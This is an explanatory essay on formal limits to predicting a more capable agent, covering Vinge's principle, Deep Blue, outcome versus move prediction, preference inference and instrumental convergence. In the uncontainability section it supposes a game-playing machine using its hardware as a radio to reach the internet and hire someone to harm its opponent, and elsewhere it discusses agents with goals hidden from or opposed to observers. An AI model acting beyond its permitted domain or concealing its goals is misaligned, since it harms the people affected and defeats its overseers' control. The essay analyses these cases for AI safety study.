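# Formal limits on predicting the behavior of a more capable agent

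## What does it mean to predict an agent that is more capable?

People often rely on an agent that is better at a task than they are, and want to know beforehand what it will do. Formal limits on such prediction are results, mostly from logic and the theory of computation, about what a weaker party can and cannot work out in advance about a stronger one. For example, a novice playing a strong chess program can correctly predict that she will lose, but she can only guess the program's next move. Whether she can predict the program therefore depends on what she has to predict. It also depends on what exactly makes the program stronger than she is.

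The idea that a stronger mind might be unpredictable in principle owes much to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In 1966 he published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee with surgically raised intelligence and a wireless link to an enormous database. He never wrote the obvious sequel, about the first human to get such treatment. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell sent a rejection letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." A writer can give a character a faster spaceship than any that exists, but the writer has to think of the character's cleverest plan. Vinge told the anecdote in a later collection, and *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, opens with it.

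Vinge later applied the idea to history as a whole. In an interview, Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, he recalled telling a 1982 conference on artificial intelligence that whatever followed superhuman intelligence would be "fundamentally unintelligible", and borrowing the word "singularity" from the physics of black holes. He said that Mark Twain, brought here by time machine, would understand the present in a day or two, but that nobody could explain it to a goldfish. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* gives a January 1983 piece in Omni magazine as his first use of the idea in print. The best-known statement of it is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). It predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and that existing models of the world would be useless from then on.

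That claim is much broader than the novice's, and the essay supports it mainly with analogies. Later writers narrowed it to Vinge's Principle, which holds that a less intelligent agent cannot predict a smarter one's exact moves in domains too complicated for perfect play. They use "Vingean uncertainty" to describe the novice's state of mind, unsure of the moves but more confident of the result. According to Arbital, we can still know a good deal about beings smarter than ourselves.

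### Agents, policies and predictors

An agent is anything that can be described by what it perceives and what it does. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian describe an agent from outside, by a function that takes everything it has perceived so far and returns its next action. They deliberately leave open whether it reasons, or thinks at all. Such a function is usually called the agent's policy. A thermostat's policy is to turn the heat on below 19 degrees, turn it off above 21, and change nothing in between. The chess program's policy gives a move for every course a game might take. Policies can also involve chance. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which proposes a numerical measure of machine intelligence, has the policy assign a probability to each possible action, so a deterministic agent always gives a single action probability 1.

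The policy is distinct from the program that computes it, and many programs can compute the same policy. The policy also depends on the machine running the program, because actions have deadlines. Russell and Subramanian describe a kind of chess program that will choose the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. They count "still thinking" as an action, so such a program's actual policy is to keep thinking until it loses on time.

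A predictor is a person or program that, given the observations so far, says what the agent will do next. Legg uses a simple version in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, where the agent's behavior is a string of 0s and 1s and the predictor is a program that takes any finite string and always outputs one bit, its guess at the next. Some predictors have only the record of past behavior, and others also have the agent's program. The record alone never determines what comes next. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, assuming the simpler rule, but *Universal Intelligence* gives a polynomial, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, that produces the same four numbers and then 58.

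### Four targets of prediction

The hardest thing to predict is the exact action, such as knight to f3. It is easier to predict a set that the action will fall in. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves (Hsu, 2025, *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, lecture notes), and the novice can list them all. She is then certain that the program's move is on her list, however well it plays, but she learns little from the list because it is long. The prediction "It will not give away its queen for nothing" would be more informative, but she would have to be less sure of it, since strong players do sacrifice queens.

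The third target is the outcome, meaning what the actions bring about, such as who wins. Predicting an agent's actions is neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the outcome. If someone told the novice the program's next move, she would still not see where it leads. Conversely, *Universal Intelligence* describes an environment so intricate that an agent in it is unlikely to foresee what it will observe next, but in which the agent is certain to get the maximum reward whatever it does.

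Finally, a predictor can attach a probability to any of these instead of answering yes or no. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about 5 percent of the events she gives a 5 percent chance happen. Arbital illustrates how easy this is with the start of a chess game, when White has 20 legal moves. If the novice gives each move 5 percent, exactly one of her 20 predictions comes true every time, so she is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about chess beyond the rules. Anyone who claims to have good probabilities for a stronger agent's behavior therefore needs a further measure of how informative those probabilities are.

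An impossibility proof for exact actions leaves the other three targets open until somebody extends it to them.

### Five ways of being ahead

In the plain sense, a more capable agent is a more skilled one, meaning that it achieves better results in a stated domain. The domain has to be stated because skill in one may not carry over to another. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match, was the stronger chess player, but *Universal Intelligence* notes that a change in the rules would have left Kasparov formidable and Deep Blue useless without substantial human help. In some domains, people can already play perfectly. They can explore tic-tac-toe completely, as Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* points out, so no machine will outplay a child who has memorized the solution.

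The other four senses (computing time, memory, program length and information) are resources, which may or may not produce skill. Two imaginary machines from the early literature both play chess perfectly but need very different amounts of time and memory. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) considers a machine that follows every line of play to its end. This takes hardly any memory, but there are about 10¹²⁰ lines, and at one line per microsecond the machine would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. The other machine looks up each position in a dictionary, which would have to cover roughly 10⁴³ positions by Shannon's estimate, as given in an earlier version of the same notes (Hsu, 2013). It would answer at once with hardly any computing, but the dictionary would be too large to store.

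More time does not necessarily mean more skill. Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours that only runs faster, and "strong superhumanity" for something beyond that. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would reach any human insight, and he clearly thought it would not.

Memory alone can change behavior. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. If players with unlimited powers know how many rounds they will play, they betray each other every time. Russell and Subramanian report Neyman's theorem about players that are simple machines with a limited number of internal states. If that number is less than exponential in the number of rounds, the game has an equilibrium in which they essentially cooperate.

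Program length is a poor measure of skill. A chess program that picks its moves using a stored list of a million coin flips is long but plays terribly. A program that searched every possible continuation to the end of the game would fit on a few pages and never make a mistake.

Information is what an agent has observed or been told. Russell and Subramanian put a filter between the state of the world and what an agent perceives, so two agents in the same place can know different things. Neither player has an information advantage in chess, the game Shannon studied, because it is a game of perfect information, where both players see the whole board. In poker, players hold cards that the others can't see, so even a champion finds it hard to predict a beginner.

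A limit proved for one of these advantages may not apply to another. The exhaustive searcher is among the easiest agents to predict if only program length counts, since a copy of its short program gets every move right, but the copy needs the same 10⁹⁰ years, so prediction is hopeless if time counts. The novice can predict every move of the chess program without knowing any chess if she may run her own copy on the same hardware before each move and the program does not randomize. However, no amount of time, memory or code will reveal a face-down card to a predictor.

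Some limits carry over from one measure to another, but this has to be shown in each case. Legg proves a lower bound on the length of general predictors, allowing them unlimited time and storage. He then argues separately that a similar bound holds for measures of complexity that count time or space, provided that flipping a single bit adds little complexity by those measures. No such argument extends the bound from program length to skill, because the exhaustive searcher is a very short program with the maximum possible skill.

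### The mathematical tools

A program is a finite list of instructions that can be written as a string of bits and run on a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. An infinite sequence of bits is computable if some program outputs its bits one after another, forever. The alternating sequence 010101… is computable, and so are the binary digits of the square root of 2, even though they look irregular. Theorems about computable sequences apply to a deterministic agent if the agent is itself a program and a program could simulate its surroundings, because its actions, coded as bits, then form a computable sequence.

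The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that produces it:

K(x) = the smallest |p| such that U(p) = x,

where U is the universal machine and |p| the length of the program p in bits. Take a million alternating bits. "Write 01 half a million times" is a complete recipe, so K is tiny. A million coin flips almost certainly have no recipe much shorter than the list of flips itself, and a count shows why: there are too few short programs to go round. Fewer than one in a million of the strings of that length have a program that saves more than 20 bits. The same definition covers sequences and functions, including policies. Changing the universal machine shifts K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two machines.

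K does not measure running time or the size of an object when written out. Shannon's dictionary would be too large for any storage device on Earth, but its K is small because the exhaustive searcher could in principle generate it. K also has a practical drawback, which is that no program can calculate it for every string, although anyone can show that K(x) is small by exhibiting a short program that outputs x.

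A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof that a program can apply and check. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of the rules. For example, a toy system might have one axiom, "0 is even", and one rule, "if n is even, so is n + 2". It can prove in three lines that 4 is even. It cannot prove the true statement that 3 is odd, because its axiom and rule never produce a statement containing the word "odd".

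Proofs matter for prediction because they can cover infinitely many cases without working through each one. For example, if a program finds a whole number by a very clever method and then prints its double, a one-line proof shows that the output is always even. The proof doesn't depend on how the method works, and it limits the output to the even numbers without determining which one the program will print.

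The diagonal argument is a way to build something that differs from every item on a list. For example, a list might begin with the sequences 0000…, 0101… and 1111…. The first bit of the first sequence, the second bit of the second, the third bit of the third and so on form the sequence 0, 1, 1…. Flipping each bit gives 1, 0, 0…, which is not on the list because it differs from the nth sequence in the nth bit.

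The same trick works against a predictor. Legg builds a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses from the earlier bits. Suppose the predictor first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat. The sequence starts with 1, so the predictor guesses 1 next, and the second bit is 0. Continuing this way gives 101010…, and the predictor is wrong about every bit.

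The sequence that defeats this predictor is about as regular as a sequence can be, and an equally simple predictor would get every bit right. The argument shows that every predictor has some sequence that defeats it, but not that any one computable sequence defeats every predictor. In fact, Legg proves that for every computable sequence, some predictor never errs. To succeed, the contrarian also needs the predictor's program and enough computing time to run it at every step before acting.

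## Why should a weaker agent be unable to predict a stronger one's moves?

The usual argument is that anyone who could foresee a stronger player's moves could simply play them. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies it to Deep Blue. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Suppose that a weaker player could foresee exactly where Deep Blue would move in any position.
2. In her own games, she could work out where Deep Blue would move and then move there.
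3. She would then play at least as well as Deep Blue.
4. But she is weaker than Deep Blue, so she cannot foresee all its moves.

If this is right, Deep Blue's programmers could not build a program that played better than they did and also know its moves in advance. As Arbital points out, they still knew that it would try to win.

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) presents the same reasoning as a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts his definition of a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person.

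The proof is a few lines long and leaves several premises unstated, each of which can fail. Being able to predict the superintelligence makes a person as smart as it is only if her predictions arrive before she has to act, cover the situations she will face, and come from her own thinking rather than from a machine. The domain must also allow someone to do better than she does.

### Time and outside help

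A reader commenting on Arbital's page points out that a patient person could in principle carry out Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper. The reader concludes that Vinge's Principle does not cover Deep Blue unless there is a time limit.

In practice, a person would not have time to repeat a chess computer's search by hand. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports that the machine averaged 126 million positions per second in its longer searches during the 1997 match against Kasparov. At that rate, a three-minute search covered about 23 billion positions. A person checking one position per second, day and night, would need roughly 700 years to choose a single move. Checking each position would actually take longer than a second, because Deep Blue's evaluation drew on more than 8,000 features.

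Someone working through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper could know exactly what it would play in a position and still lose to it, because she would run out of time. If Yampolskiy replied that speed has nothing to do with intelligence, she would already be as intelligent as Deep Blue, and this would not be a case of a weaker agent predicting a stronger one.

Novelists take advantage of the same gap. Arbital's *Vinge's Law* states that fictional characters cannot be much smarter than their authors, but it also gives some ways around this limit. An author can choose puzzles that her character is able to solve and introduce the means of solving them in earlier chapters. The science-fiction writer Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months, though he still found superhumanly intelligent characters very hard to write. Extra time helps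 an author less than it helps someone working through Deep Blue's program with a pencil, because the author has only her own ideas to work from.

Arbital's version of the argument covers only prediction "without machine aid". A novice can predict a chess program's moves by running her own copy, but she and her computer together also play exactly as well as the program does, so the argument still holds if the predictor includes her tools. Machine aid is probably the most important exception for people who want to foresee what an AI system will do, because they may have the system's program and a computer fast enough to run it.

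### Some moves, or all of them

To play as well as Deep Blue by imitating it, a weaker player needs to predict its move in every position she would reach. Some of its moves are easy to predict. If an opponent captures Deep Blue's queen and Deep Blue can safely recapture, even a novice will expect it to. Campbell and colleagues call a move forced when its score, after searching ahead, beats the scores of all the alternatives by more than a set margin. Weaker players can see many such moves, but predicting only these would not improve their own chess much, because most games also contain positions where no move is obvious. Someone who had memorized the six games of the 1997 match could recite every move Deep Blue played in it, but she would have to choose her own moves as soon as her opponent tried something else.

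The player also needs her predictions to be right. Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as the inability to predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", and he accepts that people may still do better than chance, which leaves room for very good prediction. Suppose she has a 95% chance of foreseeing each of Deep Blue's moves. If the moves are independent, she will foresee 40 in a row with probability 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, so she will usually get at least one wrong.

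Imitation does put some limit on how accurate she can be. Suppose that Deep Blue always beats a certain opponent in 40 moves, and that she wins only 1 game in 100 against him, even when she plays what she thinks Deep Blue would play. Whenever all 40 of her guesses are right she wins, so they can't all be right in more than 1 game in 100. If p is her accuracy on each move, and the moves are again independent, then

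p⁴⁰ ≤ 0.01, so p ≤ 0.89.

So a player who loses 99 games out of 100 could still predict nearly nine in ten of the stronger player's moves without contradicting this argument. Real players of that strength may do much worse, and their mistakes probably cluster in difficult positions, but testing this requires experiments.

### Domains where nobody can be better

Vinge's Principle applies only to domains too complicated for perfect play. AISafety.info's explainer *What is Vinge's principle?* calls such domains "rich" and treats richness as relative to a level of intelligence. Tic-tac-toe is not rich for most adults, since they can learn to play it perfectly. Chess is rich for everyone so far. Geopolitics is also rich, because nobody knows enough about how it works to set firm bounds on what an agent could achieve. Any domain where people keep finding better strategies must also be rich.

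The argument doesn't apply in a domain that is not rich, because no agent there is stronger, but moves can still be unpredictable. In tic-tac-toe, all nine opening moves lead to a draw with perfect play afterwards, so a perfect player might open anywhere. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each option with equal probability cannot be outplayed in the long run. A child with a die can therefore match the best player in the world even though neither can predict the other, which shows that perfect foresight, though enough to match a stronger player, is not necessary.

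Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, agrees that people can fully verify and control a fixed tic-tac-toe program. Reading the whole program lets them follow what it does, even if they would not have guessed which corner it chooses.

### Foreseeing a move without wanting to play it

A reader's comment under the forum post *more on predicting agents* raises a different objection. Alice favors teamwork and Bob favors independence. Each knows this about the other and can predict what the other will do, but both think their own approach is better. Only one of them is right, so the one who is wrong can predict the agent that does better and will still go on doing worse.

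If being more capable means getting better results, this is a gap in the proof. Being able to make the same decisions as a superintelligence doesn't help someone who prefers her own. The argument therefore works only if the predictor knows whose decisions are better and acts on that knowledge. This is easy to grant in chess, where a player who has seen Deep Blue beat the world champion has good reason to trust its move over her own. Alice and Bob could also find out whose decisions are better, as another comment suggests, by testing both approaches repeatedly in different circumstances. The objection is harder to answer where such tests are impossible, for instance if Alice and Bob are generals with rival plans for a single war.

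The predictor must also be physically able to make the moves she predicts. This is trivial in chess, but a tennis player may know exactly where a champion will serve and still be unable to hit that serve herself.

### Strategies that never come to mind

So far the weaker player has known the legal moves and had to guess which one Deep Blue would choose. A stronger agent is harder to predict when the weaker one hasn't thought of its strategy at all. The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds and can't make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do. For a novice, the best chess programs are uncontainable on the board but easy to contain in the wider world, where she knows that the program will not knock over the board.

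Yudkowsky warns that the rules of a game may not limit what every machine playing it can do. If a tic-tac-toe computer could use its transistors as a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent, it would always have had options beyond the nine squares.

He calls an agent strongly uncontainable if it can use facts we don't know, so that we would not recognize its strategy as good even if we saw it in advance. People in the 11th century would not have understood a sketch of an air conditioner, because they didn't know the facts that explain why it works, although they would have understood cooling a house with water from a nearby river.

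It is unclear how often a more capable agent would have strategies of this kind. Yampolskiy quotes arguments from Arbital on both sides. Human psychology is complicated and poorly understood, and past ways of exploiting it have often surprised people. People of the 10th century could not have anticipated the 20th, although their brains were much the same as ours. But we know the rules of chemistry well enough to doubt that even an arbitrarily smart agent could turn lead into gold using non-radioactive reagents. These arguments are largely compatible, since an agent might be strongly uncontainable in dealing with people but not in chemistry.

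The evidence from chess is mixed. *the way agi wins could look very stupid*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people can usually understand what superhuman programs do, and that it just looks dumb to them. According to the post, chess computers used roughly the piece values that people had worked out in the 18th century and won with ugly moves. If observers can follow a move once they see it, they are not facing strong uncontainability, even if they could never have predicted the move.

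Several readers disagreed. One replied that older programs played ugly moves because of their limitations, and that newer ones play beautifully. Another brought up endgame tablebases, which store perfect play for positions with only a few pieces left. One tablebase contains a win that takes 262 moves, and according to a description the reader quoted, a grandmaster understands those moves no better than someone who learned chess yesterday. Experts know the rules of chess, so an agent can evidently baffle them with a large amount of calculation, even without secret facts about the world.

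An agent can also be surprising without being stronger. Yudkowsky describes an AI that is less competent than a human overall but searches a part of a rich domain that people find hard to search. He thinks this may explain most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things. Deep Blue may be an example. The version that played Kasparov in 1996 examined 50 to 100 million positions per second and lost the match 4–2. Because Kasparov was the stronger player, the imitation argument does not rule out his predicting its moves, but his greater strength is no evidence that he could. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, said that computers play whatever move they rate as objectively best, even if it looks absurd.

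### How far the argument goes

Suppose again that a weaker player always plays her best guess at Deep Blue's move. While her guesses are right, she plays exactly as Deep Blue would. Deep Blue's whole advantage over her must therefore come from positions where she guesses wrong, so her errors must include the moves that make Deep Blue the better player. This argument holds for a deterministic program however small the gap in skill is.

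The imitation argument alone does not show how many prediction errors the weaker agent will make, or that she will make more as the gap widens. Yampolskiy suggests, as a simple heuristic, that a predictor's surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence. That may be roughly true in some domains, but he doesn't derive it, and some cases seem not to fit. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their levels apart, so he would predict the same move for both in any position. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only who he expects to win.

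*more on predicting agents* treats the ability to predict another agent as one way to define relative intelligence. For example, suppose an agent acts according to a polynomial of degree k, and a predictor can represent polynomials of degree j. The predictor can in principle be right every time if j is greater than k, but it will usually go wrong somewhere if j is smaller. This definition makes Vinge's Principle true automatically, but it also implies that a random number generator is more intelligent than anyone, because no one can predict its output.

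Yampolskiy's proof, even with the missing premises filled in, does not establish his conclusion that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". A person may be unable to foresee an agent's exact action and still be certain that it will be one of a harmless set, just as she can know that a program that doubles whole numbers will never print an odd one. Yampolskiy would have to show that the actions she can't foresee include dangerous ones. Whether they do depends on the agent's goals and what it is able to do.

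## When can the outcome be predicted although the moves cannot?

A novice playing Deep Blue is sure that she will lose but has little idea how. Arbital shows how odd this combination is by imagining a second opponent, RandomBlue. Before each of RandomBlue's turns, the novice estimates how likely Deep Blue would be to make each legal move in that position, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. If she gives a knight move 30 percent, RandomBlue will play it with a probability of 30 percent.

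The novice therefore makes the same forecast for RandomBlue's move as for Deep Blue's in every position. But she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue easily, because sooner or later RandomBlue will play one of the many moves she thinks are terrible. RandomBlue should be weaker than she is, because she would always choose the move that looks best to her and RandomBlue chooses it only some of the time.

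### Why the forecasts come apart

At first sight this should be impossible. The moves of a chess game settle its result, and the rules of probability fix the chance of a whole series of moves from the chance of each move given the earlier ones:

P(m₁, m₂, …, mₙ) = P(m₁) × P(m₂ | m₁) × … × P(mₙ | m₁, …, mₙ₋₁).

If the novice assigns the same probabilities to both opponents' moves at every turn, and would reply to both in the same way, she should assign each complete game the same probability against either opponent. She should therefore think she is equally likely to lose to either.

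Arbital's explanation is that she is not logically omniscient, meaning she does not know everything that follows from what she knows. She knows the rules of chess, which determine where each move can lead, but she could never work out all their consequences.

For example, suppose that a game contains ten positions in which Deep Blue has two plausible moves, one that wins and one that loses. The novice can't tell which is which, so she gives each a 50 percent chance. Deep Blue picks the winning move every time. RandomBlue draws its moves from the novice's forecasts, so it picks all ten winning moves in only 1 game out of 1,024. If the novice had enough computing power to follow both moves to the end of the game, she would see which one wins and forecast that Deep Blue will play it. RandomBlue would then play it too, and her two opponents would no longer differ.

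The novice's confidence about the result therefore comes from her belief that Deep Blue is trying to win and is good at it. She can infer from this that all ten choices will be sound, even though she can't use it to predict any one of them.

### Good and bad surprises

Suppose her opponent plays the queen sacrifice, a move she gave a 1 percent probability. If the opponent is RandomBlue, this is good news for her, because the random draw has probably landed on a bad move. If it is Deep Blue, she should expect to lose even sooner than she thought.

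Deep Blue plays whichever move it estimates to have the best chance of winning, so it must have rated the sacrifice above the move she expected. That could be because the expected move was worse than she thought, but the sacrifice also had to beat every other legal move, so it is more likely that the sacrifice is much stronger than it looks. She also learns that none of the rejected moves looked better to Deep Blue.

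This reasoning works only if she trusts Deep Blue's judgment more than her own. If another novice gave away a queen, she would have to decide whether the move was a deep plan or a blunder, and a blunder would usually be more likely.

### Journeys, coins and thermostats

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky describes a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict at each intersection whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight, but he is confident it will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of town.

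Yudkowsky's reasoning about the drive gives him the destination but none of the turns. He doesn't need to know where the drive starts. He only has to believe that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city. The usual ways of predicting things also give the states in between. Astronomers predict where the planets will be by working forward step by step from the present. If someone turns a coin over once a minute, anyone can say which side will be up after 100 minutes without imagining each step, and the same shortcut also gives the answer after 37 minutes.

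Readers objected that this is less remarkable than it sounds, citing examples that involve no goals. One pointed out that a pinball's path is very hard to calculate, but the ball always ends up in the hole at the bottom. In *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the post, another reader brought up coin tosses: nobody can predict a single fair toss, but in 10,000 tosses the share of heads will fall between 49 and 51 percent about 95 percent of the time.

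A commenter on the original post replied that the chances of each bounce are enough to predict where the pinball will end up, but the chances of each of Kasparov's moves are not enough to predict that he will win. One way to test this, based on RandomBlue, is to replace each step with a random draw from the observer's forecasts and see whether the outcome changes. Replacing coin tosses this way changes nothing, because they were already random draws. But if the friend's car turned at random, according to the passenger's guesses, it would almost certainly miss the airport.

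By this test, even a thermostat behaves like the friend. Another commenter observed that he could predict the temperature of a room while the thermostat was set to 20 degrees, but not when the heating would come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. If the heating came on at random times, but as often as he expected, the temperature would drift. So an agent's results can be easier to predict than its actions even if the agent is no more capable than the observer. It is enough that the agent adjusts its actions to reach a target and that the observer can't see everything it is responding to.

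### Demski's definition of agency

The AI researcher Abram Demski considers using this pattern to define what an agent is. In *Vingean agency*, he describes an observer who believes that an agent knows everything she knows, and possibly more, and pursues its goals effectively. She expects it to do at least as well as the best plan she can think of. She knows of nothing it is mistaken about, so she can predict it only by asking what would serve its goals. If it wants cheese and turns left, she concludes that there is probably cheese on the left.

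Agency defined this way depends on the observer, and it vanishes if she becomes able to foresee every step. Demski describes a spectrum from agents who know everything the observer knows to agents so simple that she can predict them completely, with cases in between where each knows things that the other doesn't. Ants have little Vingean agency for him, since he understands how they find the food in his house. But to save effort, he usually just assumes that they will find it. He suggests that all agency might be of this kind from some point of view.

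One reader asked why it is a problem that the concept of Vingean agency vanishes, since density is still a good concept even though someone who could track every molecule in a helium balloon wouldn't need it. Demski replied that he was worried about a gap in the theory. The standard theorems that describe agents by probabilities and utilities assume an observer who already knows every choice the agent would make, and for that observer Vingean agency doesn't exist.

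The assumption that the agent knows everything the observer knows is a strong one. Another reader pointed out that even an extremely intelligent agent may not have seen some of the observer's evidence. A beginner playing poker against a champion knows her own cards and the champion doesn't, so she has to track what he believes as well as what he wants. Demski's description fits chess better, because the weaker player has no private information. Demski also assumes that the observer knows the agent's goals.

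### The best of 100 options

Suppose an agent can choose any of 100 options, whose values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent sees the values and picks the option with the highest value. An observer who can't see the values has a 1 percent chance of guessing its choice.

She can still predict the value of the choice very accurately. The highest of the 100 values is below x only if all of them are, which has a probability of x¹⁰⁰. It follows that

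expected value = 100/101 ≈ 0.990,

standard deviation = √(100 / (101² × 102)) ≈ 0.01.

Suppose an agent picks the best of 100 options whose values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and an observer knows this but can't tell which option is best. The probability that the agent gets more than 0.95 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4 percent. With 10,000 options, the observer has only a 0.01 percent chance of naming the agent's choice, but she can expect its value to be about 0.9999, with a standard deviation of about 0.0001. Adding options therefore makes the agent's result easier to predict even though its choice becomes harder to predict.

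All this assumes that the agent values the options as the observer does. If its ranking is independent of hers, it will still get 0.990 on its own scale, but on her scale its choice is no better than a random one, with an expected value of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.29. Giving it 10,000 options doesn't help her. If its ranking is the exact reverse of hers, she can expect 0.01 with 100 options and 0.0001 with 10,000, so having more options makes the outcome worse for her.

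The observer can do fairly well even if the agent only partly shares her goal. If the agent adds her value for each option to an unrelated value of its own, on the same scale, and picks the option with the highest total, she can expect about 0.94. This depends on the agent's own value being unrelated to hers, and she would do much worse if the agent most liked what she most disliked.

Chess spectators can usually assume that both players want to win. But if a grandmaster has secretly taken money to lose, a spectator who knows only how strong he is will confidently predict the wrong result.

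### Inferring goals from conduct

Outside games, the observer may have to work out an agent's goal from what it does. Arbital suggests looking for a compact description of the results of its past actions. If those results have all been of the same kind, they may be the goal, and the observer can expect more of them even if she can't foresee the actions. Someone who has seen a friend drive to the airport by five different routes has good reason to think he wanted to get there.

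However, an observer can't determine what an agent wants from its behavior alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). Their first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it is given.

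The theorem implies that Deep Blue's games are consistent with a program whose goal is to win and that plays well, but equally consistent with one whose goal is to lose and that always picks the worst move for that goal. More games wouldn't help identify the goal, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the entire policy, so she can predict every action without knowing the goal.

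Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't let the observer rule out the second story about Deep Blue, even though that story seems absurdly contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the Kolmogorov complexity of the planner and reward function together, and they find that this doesn't solve the problem. Any explanation must contain enough information to generate the agent's policy, π, and some useless explanations contain little else. One says that the agent wants nothing and has a planner that always outputs π. Another says that the agent seeks reward and gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever π prescribes. In any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, these explanations are close to the simplest possible. Replacing a goal with its opposite, and the planner with one that pursues the opposite of the goal it is given, also adds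 very little complexity, so simplicity can't distinguish wanting to win from wanting to lose.

They also conjecture that a sensible account of human goals and biases is more complex than the useless explanations. Their evidence is that biases vary in intricate ways, people disagree with each other and with their earlier selves about what is rational, and nobody has found a simple recipe in several thousand years of trying.

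An observer who knows an agent's whole policy predicts its behavior just as well if she is wrong about its goal, as long as the agent's circumstances and abilities stay the same. Usually, though, she has seen only part of the policy. An employee who values honesty and one who is afraid of the boss may have identical records until the boss goes on vacation, when the two explanations lead to different predictions.

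The result is less discouraging if the observer has independent reason to think the agent chooses well, because she can then reject the explanation that Deep Blue is trying to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann would call her belief that the agent chooses well a normative assumption, which she can't derive from her observations. It is probably a better assumption for a highly capable agent than for most people. But it doesn't rule out every useless explanation. The agent could be rewarded for doing exactly what it does, in which case it would also be choosing perfectly.

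People routinely make such assumptions about each other and often agree on the results. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity. Those assumptions may be less reliable for an agent that doesn't resemble a person. A designer may have better evidence because she can examine how the agent chooses its actions, as Deep Blue's programmers could.

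### Predictions that do not need the exact goal

An observer can sometimes predict what an agent will do on the way to its goal without knowing the goal. Arbital gives the example of people finding a giant alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. They could guess that the pipes are made of hard metal to keep their shape, and that the cables carry electricity efficiently, without knowing what the aliens wanted the electricity for. Such guesses rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate goals, such as getting energy.

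Adding a step to the earlier example shows why this could happen. Before the agent sees any values, it must choose between two doors, one leading to 100 options and the other to 10. The best of 100 options is worth 0.990 to the agent on average, compared with 10/11, or about 0.909, for the best of 10. This is true for any ranking, so an observer who knows nothing about the agent's ranking can predict that it will choose the door with 100 options. She still expects its final choice to be worth only 0.5 to her, so she can predict the agent's move better than the outcome she cares about.

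Yampolskiy claims that such intermediate goals are universal and all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on them. The two-door example suggests that this claim is too strong. The prediction fails if the agent already knows that its favorite option is behind the second door, or if the drawbacks of going through the first door outweigh the benefit of the extra options. The prediction is also much weaker for an agent that is content with any value above 0.5. Ten options will satisfy such an agent in all but 1 case out of 1,024, so a slight drawback to the first door would be enough to make it choose the second. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also raises the possibility that instrumental convergence holds only weakly, or not at all, for the goals that advanced AI systems are likely to have. Predictions from instrumental convergence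 therefore require some knowledge of the goal, such as whether the agent always wants more.

### Replies to Vinge

Vinge had claimed that what came after superhuman intelligence would be unknowable, and in 1998 several writers answered him in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that this is a strong claim, since it means that nobody can know anything about that future, not just that people know little about it now. If this were true, people would have no reason to try to make things go well, because they couldn't anticipate the effects of their actions.

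Bostrom thought that some things about a superintelligence were predictable. It would probably start to colonize space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several agents competed, people could use economic reasoning to predict parts of their behavior. He also suggested that people could predict much more if they knew what the superintelligence valued. Its advanced technology would let it rearrange the world to suit its values, so the world would probably end up containing as much as possible of what it valued.

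His first prediction is a case of instrumental convergence, since matter and energy are useful for many goals. His last is like predicting 0.990 for an agent whose ranking the observer knows. He expected a superintelligence to have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake, which he thought possible. He saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to make as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one.

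Bostrom also noted that people might know which value would prevail and still know little about the future. If it were pleasure, they would have to work out which physical arrangement of the universe produces the most pleasure, which might be very hard. The novice has the same difficulty on a small scale. She can predict that she will lose, but not where the pieces will stand at the end.
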